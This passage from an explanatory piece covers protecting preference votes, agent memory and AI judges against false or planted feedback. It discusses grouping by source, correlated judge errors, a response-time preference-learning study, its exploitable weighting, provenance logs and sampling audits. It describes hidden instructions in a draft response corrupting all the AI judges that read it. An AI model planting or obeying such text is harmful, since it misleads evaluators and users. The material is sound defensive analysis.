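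A developer can limit this by grouping items by the identity of their source instead of by their text. All the reviews from one account then go into the same group, so the account can change only one vote, however much it writes. The calculation for a 7 to 2 result stays the same, except that $f$ now counts false sources. Grouping by source requires a reliable way to tell sources apart. In an agent's memory, records derived from a planted text would also have to be labeled with that text's source, or the agent's own copies would look like independent confirmation.

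Judges can make the same mistakes even when no one fakes an identity. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. For example, majority voting did not reliably stop judges from accepting nearly empty answers.

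Text planted in a response is even harder to outvote, because every judge has to read the response. A hidden instruction in one draft could corrupt all nine judgements, even though the attacker controls none of the judges. Splitting those judgements into nine groups would then give the attacker nine votes. Judges built on different models might help, but the same planted text manipulated rankers from several model families.

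### When the minority is right about itself

A genuine minority preference can look like an attack. Suppose seven users prefer short answers, while two who use screen readers want full descriptions of every image. The vote is 7 to 2 for short answers whether or not the two are lying. A rule that prevents two liars from overriding the other seven users therefore also discounts the two honest users' feedback. Removing high-impact comparisons can also discard honest minority feedback.

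For matters of taste, the alternative is to learn each person's preferences separately. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to predict someone's choices from a few of their earlier comparisons in the prompt. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't do this correctly for every new person from their choices alone. A choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly, so they also give the model the time each choice took. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

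In a synthetic test, a GPT-2 model without response times predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for people like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for people with unfamiliar preferences. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. In a test based on 42 people's real food choices, accuracy on unfamiliar people with 16 earlier choices was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

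"Robust" here means that the model handles unfamiliar preferences, and Sun and colleagues did not test false feedback. Their formula may even help an attacker, because it divides each choice by its response time and averages the results. A false choice with a reported time of 0.0025 therefore counts a hundred times as much as one with a time of 0.25. A minimum response time would limit that extra weight.

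Learning separately for each user also means that no other users' opinions can outvote a false record. Someone who can write to one user's stored preferences may control all the information the model has about that user. Separate learning therefore makes sense for preferences about style, but a question with a factual answer, such as whether a supplier delivers on time, is better answered by combining many sources.

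### Cheaper measures

One precaution that doesn't require running the model several times is to record where each item of feedback came from. This doesn't stop a false item from misleading the model, but once someone discovers the item, the developer can find and delete everything else from the same source. The developer has to keep the record where an attacker can't edit it.

Checking a random sample of items against known answers can reveal an attack. If 10% of the items are false, checking 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one false item. If only 1% are false, the chance is 18%, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread corruption but poor at finding a few well-chosen false items. It may be better to check the items with the most influence, such as the reviews behind a narrow win. Both kinds of check work for test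 results and factual claims, where someone can establish the truth, but not for preferences, which have no correct answers to check against.

Of the three methods, limiting how much one source can add probably gives the most protection for the effort. If both zeros in the first example came from one account and the system accepted only one score per account, the mean would rise from 5.7 to 6.7 without a more complicated rule. The limit has little effect if new accounts are free. A shop could accept ratings only from people who have bought something, so that an attacker would have to make another purchase for each extra false vote.
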